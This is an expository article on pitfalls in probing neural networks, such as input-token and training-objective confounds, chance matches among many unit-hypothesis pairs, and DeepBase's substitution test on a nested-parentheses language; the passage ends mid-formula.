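# Confounds in probing neural networks: when a probe finds the input token or the training objective instead of the concept

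## What a probe measures and two ways its target can mislead

A probe is a small classifier, or a statistical measure such as a correlation, that a researcher fits to a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the input, without changing the network. The method entered language processing around 2015, when researchers began to train classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties, and it remains one of the most common ways to study the internals of large language models. Probes are appealing because training produces millions or billions of unlabeled numbers, and a probe can relate them to named properties. Their main weakness is that a probe can predict a property well only because the property nearly coincides with the symbol the network has just read or with the output it was trained to produce. The activity would carry both of these in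 any case.

### Units, tokens and training

A neural network consists of layers, each with many units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by weights, adds the products and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones.

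A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which may be characters, words or pieces of words. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama-2-7b, which splits "northeastern" into four tokens, none of which means north or east. Here, $X_t$ is the token at position $t$, $X_{t+1}$ is the next token, and $H_t$ is the list of activations in one chosen layer once the network has read $X_t$. At that point the network has had access to $X_1, \dots, X_t$ but not $X_{t+1}$.

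Language models of this kind learn from a single task, predicting the next token. At every position the network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and training lowers the loss $-\log p(X_{t+1} \mid X_1, \dots, X_t)$, which is small when the network gave a high probability to the token that followed. Older recurrent networks carry their activations from one token to the next, so $H_t$ depends on $X_t$ and $H_{t-1}$. Transformers, the design behind current large language models, keep separate activations for each position and use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier positions.

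### Building a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. She runs the model over some thousands of sentences and stores $H_t$ for every noun and verb. To each stored list of activations she attaches a label, "noun" or "verb". This label is the target. She then fits a classifier to one part of the data and scores it on the rest, which it has not met before. For the classifier itself, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the usual linear form

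$$\hat{y} = g(W H_t + b),$$

where fitting determines the weights $W$ and the offset $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. With two classes this comes down to weighting each activation, adding up and checking whether the sum passes a threshold. Researchers like linear probes because so simple a classifier has little room to work out the property on its own.

The researcher also has to choose a layer and a position. Feucht and colleagues used 428,000 tokens of text to fit a separate probe for every layer of Llama-2-7b and for five positions, from three tokens before the current one to one token after it. Other researchers measure how closely a single unit's activation follows a label. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, treat this as explanation at the level of the neuron rather than the layer. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for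 NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) lists "auxiliary task", "diagnostic classifier" and "decoding" as other terms for probing.

The target is only a column of labels, which the researcher wants to stand for the intended concept, $C$. The fitting procedure has no access to that intention, so it can use any regularity in the activations that reproduces the labels.

### What a high score shows

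Suppose the probe scores 87.8% on the held-out words. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, opens his discussion of the method's limits with this figure and asks whether it is high or low. The answer depends on what the score is compared with. If 85% of the words are nouns, always answering "noun" would score almost as well. Belinkov therefore recommends comparing the score with a baseline, such as the most common label or a probe on simpler word vectors, and with an upper bound, such as human performance or a model trained directly on the probing task. If the score is high relative to a sensible baseline, it shows that a classifier of this type can predict the target from the activations. Belinkov also notes that fitting a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between activations and label, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

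Researchers have often claimed more, and Belinkov observes that this literature uses words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them precisely. It helps to separate three stronger claims: that the network represents the concept, that it computed it, and that it uses it.

Here, a network represents a concept if its activations track the concept itself, even on inputs where the concept doesn't coincide with the features that usually accompany it. Barez and colleagues mention a simple way this can fail, which is that a probe for part of speech may score well because it detects word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

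A probe can detect a concept that the network's layers did not compute. The answer may already be in the input, as with a word that can only be a noun, or the probe's classifier may compute it. Alishahi and colleagues warn of this second possibility, and Barez and colleagues accordingly distinguish a property that the activations encode from one that a classifier can merely compute from them.

Saying that a network uses information means that removing or changing that information would change the network's output. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov attributes the gap between what a probe finds and what the network uses to the procedure, because the probe is trained on a separate task after the network has been trained, and nothing links the probe's success to the network's output. The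 experiments he reviews had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to alter a language model's activations, and the model got better at examples designed to test verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the activations and found that removing a property with a high probing score did not necessarily cause a large loss in language modelling. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe on BAGEL, a model for images and text, that reached at least 99.9% accuracy at every layer, although interventions on the tested directions had no spatially selective effect. In a second model, Chameleon-7B, an equally accurate probe did go with a working intervention, so probe accuracy alone could not distinguish the two models.

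Belinkov also cautions that a finite dataset only approximates the task it is meant to represent, and that the researcher must choose the property in advance. The second limitation makes the confounds that follow possible, because the procedure does not reveal whether a simpler property would have fit the labels just as well.

### The input confound

An input confound exists when the current token, alone or with its neighbours, is enough to predict the target without the intended concept. In the simplest case, a rule $r$ assigns a label to each token in the vocabulary, and $r(X_t) = C$ for nearly all examples in the probing data.

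If a network reads English one character at a time, a probe will easily find the property "this character is a comma". Suppose a researcher then labels the same text for the ends of clauses, and commas and full stops mark nearly all of them in her sample. A probe for clause endings will do about as well as a probe for those two punctuation marks, whether or not the network has learned anything about clauses. If the punctuation rule $r$ agrees with the labels on 95% of the examples, and a probe recovers $r(X_t)$ from the activations with 1% error, the probe must score at least 94% on the clause labels, because it can be wrong only where $r$ disagrees with the label or the probe fails to recover $r(X_t)$.

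The second step rarely fails by much, because the network computes $H_t$ from $X_t$. In a transformer the dependence is visible in the arithmetic. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the activations after layer $\ell$ as a running sum, which for a single position comes to

$$H_t^{(\ell)} = E(X_t) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (A_k + M_k).$$

Here $E(X_t)$ is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the network's input, and $A_k$ and $M_k$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $k$ add to it. The token's embedding is therefore one of the terms in the sum.

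In principle, all the information about the token survives the later additions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard conditions, two different prompts lead to different activations at the last token with probability one, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models without a single collision. However, a linear probe may not be able to exploit the difference between two lists of activations. Feucht and colleagues found that linear probes recovered the current token less and less well with depth, and that on the last token of a multi-token word or name, accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers. Given the theorem, what they call "erasure" is better understood as a change of format, in which different tokens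 still produce different activations but a linear probe can no longer identify the token from them.

Vocabulary size also matters. If a layer has at least as many units as there are tokens, and the embeddings are linearly independent, a linear probe on the embeddings can reproduce any labelling of the vocabulary. A network with a vocabulary of a hundred characters can meet both conditions. Llama-2-7b cannot, because it has 32,000 tokens and far fewer units per layer. A linear probe can still easily pick out single tokens and groups of tokens with similar embeddings, though, and most targets in linguistics are groups of that kind.

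Neighbouring words can mislead in the same way as the current one, up to the wording of a whole passage. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a user's query calls for, on three axes at once. On the main test the probe for Llama 3.1 8B got all three right for 94.0% of queries. A classifier that saw only which words occurred in the query, and never touched the model, managed 83.3%. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording the figures were 60.5% and 38.6%. The probe kept an advantage, so wording does not explain all of its success, but anyone who had seen only the 94.0% would have had no idea how much of it the words could supply. (The misleading queries may also be harder for other reasons, and the fall in the probe's score is therefore no exact measure of its reliance on wording.)

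### The objective confound

A target has an objective confound when one could predict it from what the network was trained to output, without using the intended concept. A language model is trained to output the next token, so the simplest case is a rule $r$ for which $r(X_{t+1}) = C$ on nearly all examples.

Suppose a hidden unit in the character-level network has a high activation on the last letter of most words. In ordinary text, the last letters of words and the characters before a space are almost the same positions, and a network that learns to predict characters has to raise the probability of a space there. The unit may therefore only contribute to that prediction, rather than detect word endings.

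Training puts the forecast into $H_t$ in a form that suits a linear probe. The last layer's activations at position $t$ are, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, the only state from which a transformer can produce the next token. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) gives the final step as

$$p(\cdot \mid X_1, \dots, X_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_u\,\mathrm{norm}(H_t^{(L)})\big),$$

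where $L$ is the last layer, "norm" rescales the activations, $W_u$ holds one row of weights per token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. It follows that the log-odds between any two tokens $a$ and $b$ are $(w_a - w_b) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(H_t^{(L)})$, with $w_a$ and $w_b$ their rows in $W_u$. That is already a linear probe, and the network has fitted it during training.

The two confounds differ because the network is given $X_t$ but can only predict $X_{t+1}$. $H_t$ cannot contain more information about the next token than the preceding text does, so a probe for the actual next token will do badly where the text is unpredictable. However, the last layer contains the network's complete forecast, so a probe for a concept closely correlated with that forecast can be confounded by the training objective even where the forecast is wrong.

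Information about the next token also appears before the last layer. Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens, a technique that applies $W_u$ to the activations of earlier layers. It often shows the eventual prediction forming there, but it is unreliable when those layers organise their activations differently, as they may. In the probes of Feucht and colleagues, accuracy on the next token rose through the layers of Llama-2-7b as accuracy on the current token fell. This suggests that input confounds matter most in early layers and objective confounds in late ones. However, *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites a body of probing work that found information in activations beyond the next-token predictions. Closeness to the training objective is therefore a reason to suspect a finding, but does not by itself refute it.

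*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows how the choice of position can introduce the confound. Braun asks whether activations reveal that a model was trained on a test question. If the activations come from after the correct answer, he argues, the probe can approximate how well the model scores that answer, and will separate questions that are easy for the model from hard ones. Since prior exposure raises scores, such a probe may appear to detect memory when it only reflects the model's accuracy. Braun therefore takes the activations before the answer begins.

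Sometimes the two confounds cannot be told apart. In English, "u" nearly always follows "q", so a probe for "the next letter is u" that succeeds after "q" may be detecting either the current letter or the model's prediction of the next one.

### Other ways to be wrong, and a way to be right

An over-powerful probe is a different problem from a confound. A classifier with several layers of its own can memorise its training labels or compute the property from other information in the activations. Because the fault lies with the probe, researchers can use a simpler one, or use control tasks, which give it random labels to learn, to measure how much it memorises. These steps don't remove a confound, because even the simplest linear probe will find the comma first.

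Matches can also arise by chance. Someone who tests 1,000 units against a criterion that 5% of unrelated units would meet should expect about 50 matches from luck, and most of them will disappear on fresh text. A confounded match will persist, because fresh text of the same kind also has commas at the ends of its clauses. Held-out data therefore protect against luck and memorisation but not against confounds, and more data only make the confounded score more precise.

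Whether a match counts as a false positive depends on the claim. Feucht and colleagues set out to find the current and next tokens, so for them a probe that recovers either is a success. A unit that responds to commas is a correct finding for a researcher who asked about commas, but a false positive if she reports that it tracks clause endings. To notice the error, she needs text in which the token and the structure vary separately, such as lists, where commas don't mark clause endings, or an artificial language of digits and brackets, where she can change a digit without changing the nesting level.

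## 2015 to 2018: matching hidden units to hypotheses, and the false matches that follow

Researchers first looked for meaningful units by eye. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). They then printed passages with each character coloured by the state of a single unit. If the colour changed at an opening quotation mark and changed back at the closing one, the unit seemed to detect quotations.

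The networks they inspected were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a recurrent design in which each unit has a memory cell. At every character the content of the cell changes according to

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is new content between −1 and 1. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much old content the cell keeps and how much new content it takes in. One cell started each line with a high value that fell slowly until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotations, comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented.

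The current character can't explain a quotation cell, because the same letters appear inside and outside quotation marks. The cell also worked on a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. On *War and Peace*, the best recurrent network had a test loss of 1.077, against 1.195 for a model that used only the previous 20 characters. The recurrent networks also did especially well on characters that depend on distant context. So the information was somewhere in the network. A coloured passage is much weaker evidence that a particular cell holds it, because it doesn't show how closely the cell follows quotations in the rest of the text, or how many cells someone looked at before finding it.

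*LSTMVis* (2016) offered a visual tool for the same kind of inspection. In its test case, an LSTM trained on strings of parentheses and digits, the plotted states changed mostly at parentheses and seemed to reflect the nesting level. Each digit also gives the nesting level, which later made the example useful for a different reason. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) plotted how often the gates of a smaller network were almost fully open or closed. Some cells acted as memory much of the time, but the paper concedes that such results are hard to interpret.

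### From pictures to scores

Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *I Like the Way You Think!*, replaced visual judgement with a program called Luigi. The user writes a hypothesis function that labels every input symbol, for instance 1 inside a comment and 0 elsewhere. Luigi runs the network and the function over the same text and ranks the units by how strongly their activations depend on the labels.

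To repeat the earlier finding, they trained an LSTM with 128 units on Linux source code and correlated each unit with dozens of automatically generated functions for features such as brackets, keywords and nesting level. Luigi picked out about a dozen specialised units. Unit 53 appeared to track comments and unit 127 parentheses.

Luigi can also score units as a group. An LSTM with four hidden units had learned to evaluate Boolean expressions such as 1|0&1&1 with 99.9% accuracy. Sellam and colleagues wrote several finite-state machines (programs that move between a few fixed states as they read) that could also evaluate these expressions. A classifier predicted the state of the best-matching machine from the four activations with more than 99% accuracy. When they plotted the activations, the points clustered by state and, within each state, by the current character, so the same activations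 also carried information about the input. Sellam and colleagues warned that a correlation doesn't guarantee that a unit has learned the hypothesis, and proposed checking matches by altering the text or forcing a unit to a chosen value.

The same group then built a larger system, *DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018). They observed that many published analyses follow one procedure, which they named deep neural inspection. A unit $u$ yields one activation per symbol, $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and a hypothesis function $h$ yields one label per symbol, $h_1, \dots, h_n$. For the database query "SELECT 1 FROM a", a function for the keyword SELECT returns 1 for each of the keyword's six characters and 0 for each of the remaining nine. An affinity measure compares the two sequences and returns a score for each unit, for a group of units, or for both. Deep neural inspection computes these scores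 for every combination of units, functions and measures that the user requests.

For single units the default measure is Pearson's correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)(h_t - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (h_t - \bar h)^2}},$$

which is 1 or −1 if one sequence is an exact linear function of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relation. For groups, DeepBase fits a logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, to all the activations at once. An L1 penalty adds $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$ to the quantity that fitting minimises, and this pushes many of the weights $w_i$ to exactly zero. The units with non-zero weights form the group that the system reports. The group's score is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of predicted 1s that are correct and recall $R$ is the share of true 1s that the classifier finds. Unlike accuracy, $F_1$ gives no credit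 to a classifier that always answers 0 because most labels are 0.

When Sellam and colleagues applied the L1 method to one layer of a translation network, it selected 372 of the 500 units for verbs, 62 for conjunctions such as "and", and nine for punctuation such as the full stop. They describe these as units found to detect the feature, but a non-zero weight isn't enough to show that. A unit can get a non-zero weight because it cancels out something irrelevant in another unit, and a good detector can get a weight of zero because a second unit duplicates it.

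The form of the label matters as much as the measure. DeepBase can turn each part of a parsed expression into a label that applies throughout the part or one that marks only its two ends. For the expression ((1+2)) the possibilities are:

| Label | ( | ( | 1 | + | 2 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer pair, throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inner pair, throughout | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
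| Outer pair, ends only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inner pair, ends only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nesting depth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A unit that merely recognises parentheses will score well on the ends-only labels, because those labels are 1 only at parentheses. The labels that apply throughout avoid this problem because they continue across digits and plus signs, but they change rarely, which makes chance matches more likely.

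### What the search returns by chance

In DeepBase's speed tests, the networks read database queries generated from a grammar. There were 190 hypothesis functions, two for each grammatical category, and computing correlations meant comparing up to 194,560 pairs of unit and function, which is what 190 functions and 1,024 units would give. If no unit had any real relation to any function, and someone accepted every pair that passed a significance test at the 1% level, the expected number of false matches would be

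$$194{,}560 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}950.$$

The calculation assumes that every pair is unrelated and that the test passes unrelated pairs 1% of the time. The pairs don't have to be independent, because expected values add up either way, but dependence can change how much the count varies. If the pairs were independent, the count would nearly always fall between about 1,860 and 2,030. Units in the same network often resemble each other, though, as do labels from the same grammar, so one accidental match may come with hundreds of near-copies, and the count could vary much more. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests and would require a p-value below about $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

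Sellam and colleagues ranked pairs by score instead of applying a significance test of this kind, and acknowledged that selecting high scorers from so many comparisons can produce false positives. Ranking gives some protection if there is enough text. The default benchmark had 890,880 symbols. If these were independent, a correlation of only 0.003 would pass the 1% test, but chance would essentially never produce a correlation of 0.8, the cut-off in one of their example queries. On a passage of 100 independent symbols, which is about the length people usually use when they inspect plots by eye, the best of 194,560 unrelated pairs would typically reach a correlation of about 0.4.

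The symbols are not independent, although all of this requires them to be. The benchmark cut its queries into windows of 30 characters, each starting five characters after the previous one, so most characters were counted six times. Even without that overlap, neighbouring characters in a text have related labels and activations.

### Why slow labels match slow units

Nesting depth stays constant between parentheses, and many hidden units also change slowly. In an LSTM, a cell whose forget gate $f_t$ stays near 1 keeps almost all its old content, and Karpathy and colleagues found several cells that did this nearly all the time. A slow unit and a slow label each make only a few large changes over a passage, and those changes can easily coincide by chance.

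A standard approximation from the statistics of time series shows how much this matters. For two unrelated sequences, the variance of their correlation over $n$ symbols is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty} \rho_u(k)\,\rho_h(k),$$

where $\rho_u(k)$ is the correlation between the unit's activations $k$ symbols apart, and $\rho_h(k)$ is the same for the label. For independent symbols only the term $k = 0$ remains and the variance is $1/n$. If the correlation falls by a tenth with each further symbol in both sequences, so that $\rho(k) = 0.9^{|k|}$, the sum comes to $(1 + 0.81)/(1 - 0.81) \approx 9.5$. The text then provides as much evidence as one with about a tenth as many independent symbols. A test that still counts every symbol separately would pass about 40% of unrelated pairs at its nominal 1% level. If all 194,560 pairs were this slow, that would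 mean nearly 79,000 false matches instead of 1,950.

This happens only when both sequences change slowly. If either one varies independently from symbol to symbol, every product except the one at $k = 0$ is zero. An ends-only label is therefore much less prone to this problem than a depth label, but more prone to the input confound.

Neuroscientists have had the same problem with brain recordings. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, examined a common method for finding neurons that represent how rewarding an action is. They simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and had no connection with the task, then matched them with reward values from simulated learning sessions. The method classified 42% of these neurons as representing the value of an action, when chance should have given slightly less than 10%. It also identified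 42% of simulated neurons that did represent such values, so in this setting a positive result couldn't distinguish the two kinds of neuron. They used random drift as an illustration and don't claim that real neurons behave in exactly this way, but other kinds of slow change also break the test's assumption.

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) deals with slow drift by comparing real results with null distributions. For one variable, the side on which a stimulus appeared, the null distribution came from artificial sessions. A similar check is easy to run on a language model. One can pair the activations from each text with labels from a different text of the same length, repeat this many times, and count how often the mismatched pairs score as highly as the real one. Mismatched labels change as slowly as the correct ones, so the comparison accounts for slow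 change.

Sequences that change slowly can also share a trend, and adding more text doesn't remove the trend. The WHERE clause comes near the end of a database query, so a unit that only counts characters will correlate with "inside a WHERE clause" in every new batch. Mismatched labels also help here, because they preserve the tendency of WHERE clauses to come late.

### What the false matches look like

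A chance match looks like an ordinary discovery until someone repeats the analysis. Méloux and colleagues (2025) produced some deliberately in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They passed sentences from 300 film reviews through a version of BERT, a widely used transformer, with entirely random weights, and summarised each layer's activations by their main directions of variation. Some of these directions correlated at the 5% significance level with whether a sentence was positive or negative, even though the network had never learned anything. The individual correlations were weak, and Méloux and colleagues do not expect them to survive a correction for the number of tests.

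Other matches are strong and repeatable but also appear in randomly chosen units. In one of DeepBase's tests, training pushed some units in a small network to follow the current nesting level. The search selected units for that hypothesis, but when the researchers changed the input, these units responded no differently from randomly chosen ones. Sellam and colleagues attribute this to the hypothesis being nearly identical to the network's own task. A ranking of units can't reveal the problem, because some units will rank highest even if they barely differ from the rest.

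Units that detect a token can score highly for a concept and be mislabelled as detecting that concept. DeepBase's database network scored higher for the string "ORDER" than for the grammatical rule that covers what a query sorts by. Sellam and colleagues reasonably took this to mean that the network needs the keyword to learn the rule. But the rule applies just after the keyword, so part of the rule's score could come from units that still carry a trace of the word. They confirmed this kind of error in another case, where units that seemed to register the fourth nesting level turned out to recognise the digit 4.

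The last kind of false match is consistent within one dataset but changes in another. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four sources and looked at the ten that most strongly activated a given unit in BERT's final layer. On text from the website Quora, unit 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and reported an event. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each pattern would have looked like a convincing interpretation to someone who had only that dataset.

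To measure how common this was, they asked two people to look for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating sentences or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 80% of the unit sets and for only 14% of the random selections, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. However, the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the units. A recognisable pattern was therefore no sign that a unit was special. Across the four datasets, each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

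Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to the geometry of the activations. BERT places similar sentences close together, and the four datasets occupy largely separate regions. The sentences furthest out in any given direction tend to be close to one another, so they share a topic, which depends on the region the dataset occupies. Differences between annotators also contributed, as some were far quicker to see patterns than others.

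An affinity score that uses all the text, rather than the top ten sentences, avoids the problem of extremes but still depends on the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether words became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. In any one dataset this held for between 23% and 30% of the pairs of unit and word, against 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for 1.9%, far more than four independent coincidences would give. So some directions have a stable relation to words, but most relations found in a single dataset don't extend to all the others. The researchers studied mainly the last layer of one model and annotated only 25 units. Testing an interpretation on several datasets, as they advise, takes little effort, but it won't help if the same confound appears in all of them, as commas at the ends of clauses would.

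### The dead salmon argument

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Analyses common at the time reported spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The scanner had measured a very large number of spots, and these analyses did not correct for that. The demonstration became part of a wider reform of statistics in neuroscience.

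Méloux and colleagues argue that the study of neural networks needs a similar reform, and that correcting for multiple tests is only the easy part. They distinguish four problems. The first is ordinary estimation error, such as chance matches. The second is that no available explanation fits well. The third is that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, which they call non-identifiability and regard as the deepest problem. The fourth is that the researcher measures one thing and claims another, for instance by taking a probe's accuracy as proof that the network computes a concept.

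They define an explanation $e$ as a simpler model that answers questions about the network. Its expected error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

where $\mu$ says which questions matter and $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. Matching units to hypothesis functions fits this scheme well. If every 4 in the text stands at nesting level four, and nothing else does, then "this unit recognises the digit 4" and "this unit recognises level four" make identical predictions, so their errors are equal. As with commas and clause endings, more text of the same kind won't separate them, and neither will a correction for multiple tests. That takes questions on which the two disagree, and if one of the candidates is exactly right, adding questions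 can only reduce the number that remain.

Their practical remedy is a set of reporting duties. Researchers should say what they want to explain and which explanations they considered, report how well the best one fits and how uncertain it is, and compare it with what the same method finds in systems that lack the supposed mechanism. For this comparison they use $B$ randomised versions of the network and compute

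$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099. Probes for positive and negative film reviews did better than guessing on every layer of trained BERT, but on no layer did they differ significantly from probes on the randomised versions. In another model, probes for the geographical position of named places did beat the randomised versions in the final layers, so some probes do pass the test.

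The test would be impractical if applied to each pair separately in a search as large as DeepBase's, because reaching the corrected threshold of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ would require more than 19 million randomised networks. It takes much less computation to record only the highest score that each randomised network yields anywhere in the search and compare the real network's highest scores with those. However, scores for all the other labels would then be judged against those for easy labels such as full stops.

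Méloux and colleagues also respond to the objection that better methods will solve these problems. They reply that most of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers adopted one at a time. Another objection is that a network implements one particular algorithm and the task is to find it. They reply that researchers still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Preferring the simpler explanation can break some ties, but they give an example in which two explanations are equally simple. Researchers who used this rule to decide between the digit and the nesting level would presumably choose the digit, which is a sensible default but would be wrong for a network that tracks depth.

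A better defence of large searches is that Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, from their framework, and Sellam and colleagues describe their own procedure as data mining. If the search is exploratory, 1,950 chance matches are acceptable in a list of candidates. This defence holds as long as nobody treats the candidates as findings before testing them on inputs that weren't used in the search, including inputs for which the rival explanations predict different results.

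## 2016 to 2018: telling a digit from a nesting level by changing the input

It can be hard to separate a concept from the symbol that goes with it, even in a simple artificial language. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues designed one such language in *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) to demonstrate LSTMVis, their tool for plotting hidden units. Its seven symbols are the two parentheses and the digits 0 to 4. Parentheses must balance and can nest at most four deep. Digits appear at random, but each must equal the number of parentheses open at that point. The string "(1(22)1)" is legal, but "(1(1))" is not, because its second 1 is inside two pairs of parentheses.

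The intended concept is the nesting level. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, define it as the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones:

$$d_t = \mathrm{count}(X_{1:t}, \text{“(”}) - \mathrm{count}(X_{1:t}, \text{“)”}).$$

The labels are therefore beyond dispute, which is rarely true of labels for clauses or parts of speech. But each digit always matches its nesting level, so only five of the 25 possible combinations of digit and level ever occur. As a result, a unit that counts parentheses and a unit that only recognises the digit 4 will agree, at every digit in every string, on whether the level is four.

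### What LSTMVis found at the fourth level

Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol. To check whether its cells reflected the nesting level, as the plots suggested, they selected the two symbols "(4", where the fourth level begins. LSTMVis treats a cell as "on" over a selection if its value reaches a chosen threshold at every selected symbol, and then searches for other stretches of text where the same cells are on. Several cells were on over "(4", and they were also on at other places nearby at level four, including the longer run "(444" and an empty pair of parentheses.

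Selecting two symbols rules out the simplest explanations, because a cell that responds only to the digit 4 is off at the parenthesis, and one that responds only to an opening parenthesis is off at the 4. The empty pair contains no digit. This is some evidence that the cells followed the level, but it comes from one plotted passage, with 600 cells to choose from. A cell that switched on at level two and stayed on would also match the selection, as would a slow cell that was on for another reason. Users of LSTMVis can exclude such cells by requiring them to be off just before the selection. Cells that help to predict the next symbol would still remain, because the same symbols can follow "(" and "4" at the fourth level. Strobelt and colleagues presented the example as a proof of concept that agreed with earlier work on simple languages, and did not try to decide between these explanations.

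### Two rules that almost coincide

Sellam and colleagues took up the language to find out when DeepBase, their program for matching units to hypothesis functions, credits units with the wrong concept. One of their hypotheses was that the current nesting level is 4. The rival rule is that the current symbol is 4. Their example string 0(1(2((44)))) has 13 characters, and how often the two rules agree on it depends on whether the parentheses around the fourth level belong to that level:

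| | 0 | ( | 1 | ( | 2 | ( | ( | 4 | 4 | ) | ) | ) | ) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol is 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Level is 4, neither parenthesis counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 of 13 |
| Level is 4, opening parenthesis counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 of 13 |
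| Level is 4, both parentheses count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 of 13 |

The formula for $d_t$ gives the row with 12 agreements, because the level rises as soon as the network reads an opening parenthesis and falls as soon as it reads a closing one. As a predictor of the level, the digit rule has $F_1$ scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.67 in the three cases. A unit that had learned nothing about nesting could therefore get a high affinity score on this string, and a perfect score with one choice of labels.

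The disagreements all fall on parentheses. Strings in which the fourth level is empty, such as "(((())))", are more informative because they reach level four without containing a 4. A researcher who scored only those strings would already learn something they would miss by averaging over all strings.

### The substitution test

DeepBase includes a procedure for checking its own matches, which Sellam and colleagues compare to a randomised controlled trial. It starts with a hypothesis function $h$ and a group of units that scored highly for it. The researcher takes a string and keeps everything before position $k$ fixed. She then replaces the symbol $s$ at position $k$ in two different ways. The baseline perturbation puts in a different symbol $s^b$ for which $h$ returns the same label as before. The treatment perturbation puts in a symbol $s^t$ for which $h$ returns a different label. If $a(s)$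 is the activation when the network reads $s$ after the fixed prefix, the two changes are

$$\Delta^b = a(s^b) - a(s), \qquad \Delta^t = a(s^t) - a(s).$$

Sellam and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "He watched Rick and Morty." and a function that marks coordinating conjunctions. Replacing "and" with "or" is a baseline perturbation, and replacing it with "chicken" is a treatment perturbation. Units that detect conjunctions should change more for "chicken" than for "or". The null hypothesis is that, over many prefixes and replacements, $\Delta^b$ and $\Delta^t$ come from the same distribution.

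To measure how far apart the two sets of changes are, the procedure uses the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well points fall into clusters. For each change $i$, let $p_i$ be its average distance to the other changes of the same kind and $q_i$ its average distance to the changes of the other kind. The score for that change is

$$S_i = \frac{q_i - p_i}{\max(p_i, q_i)},$$

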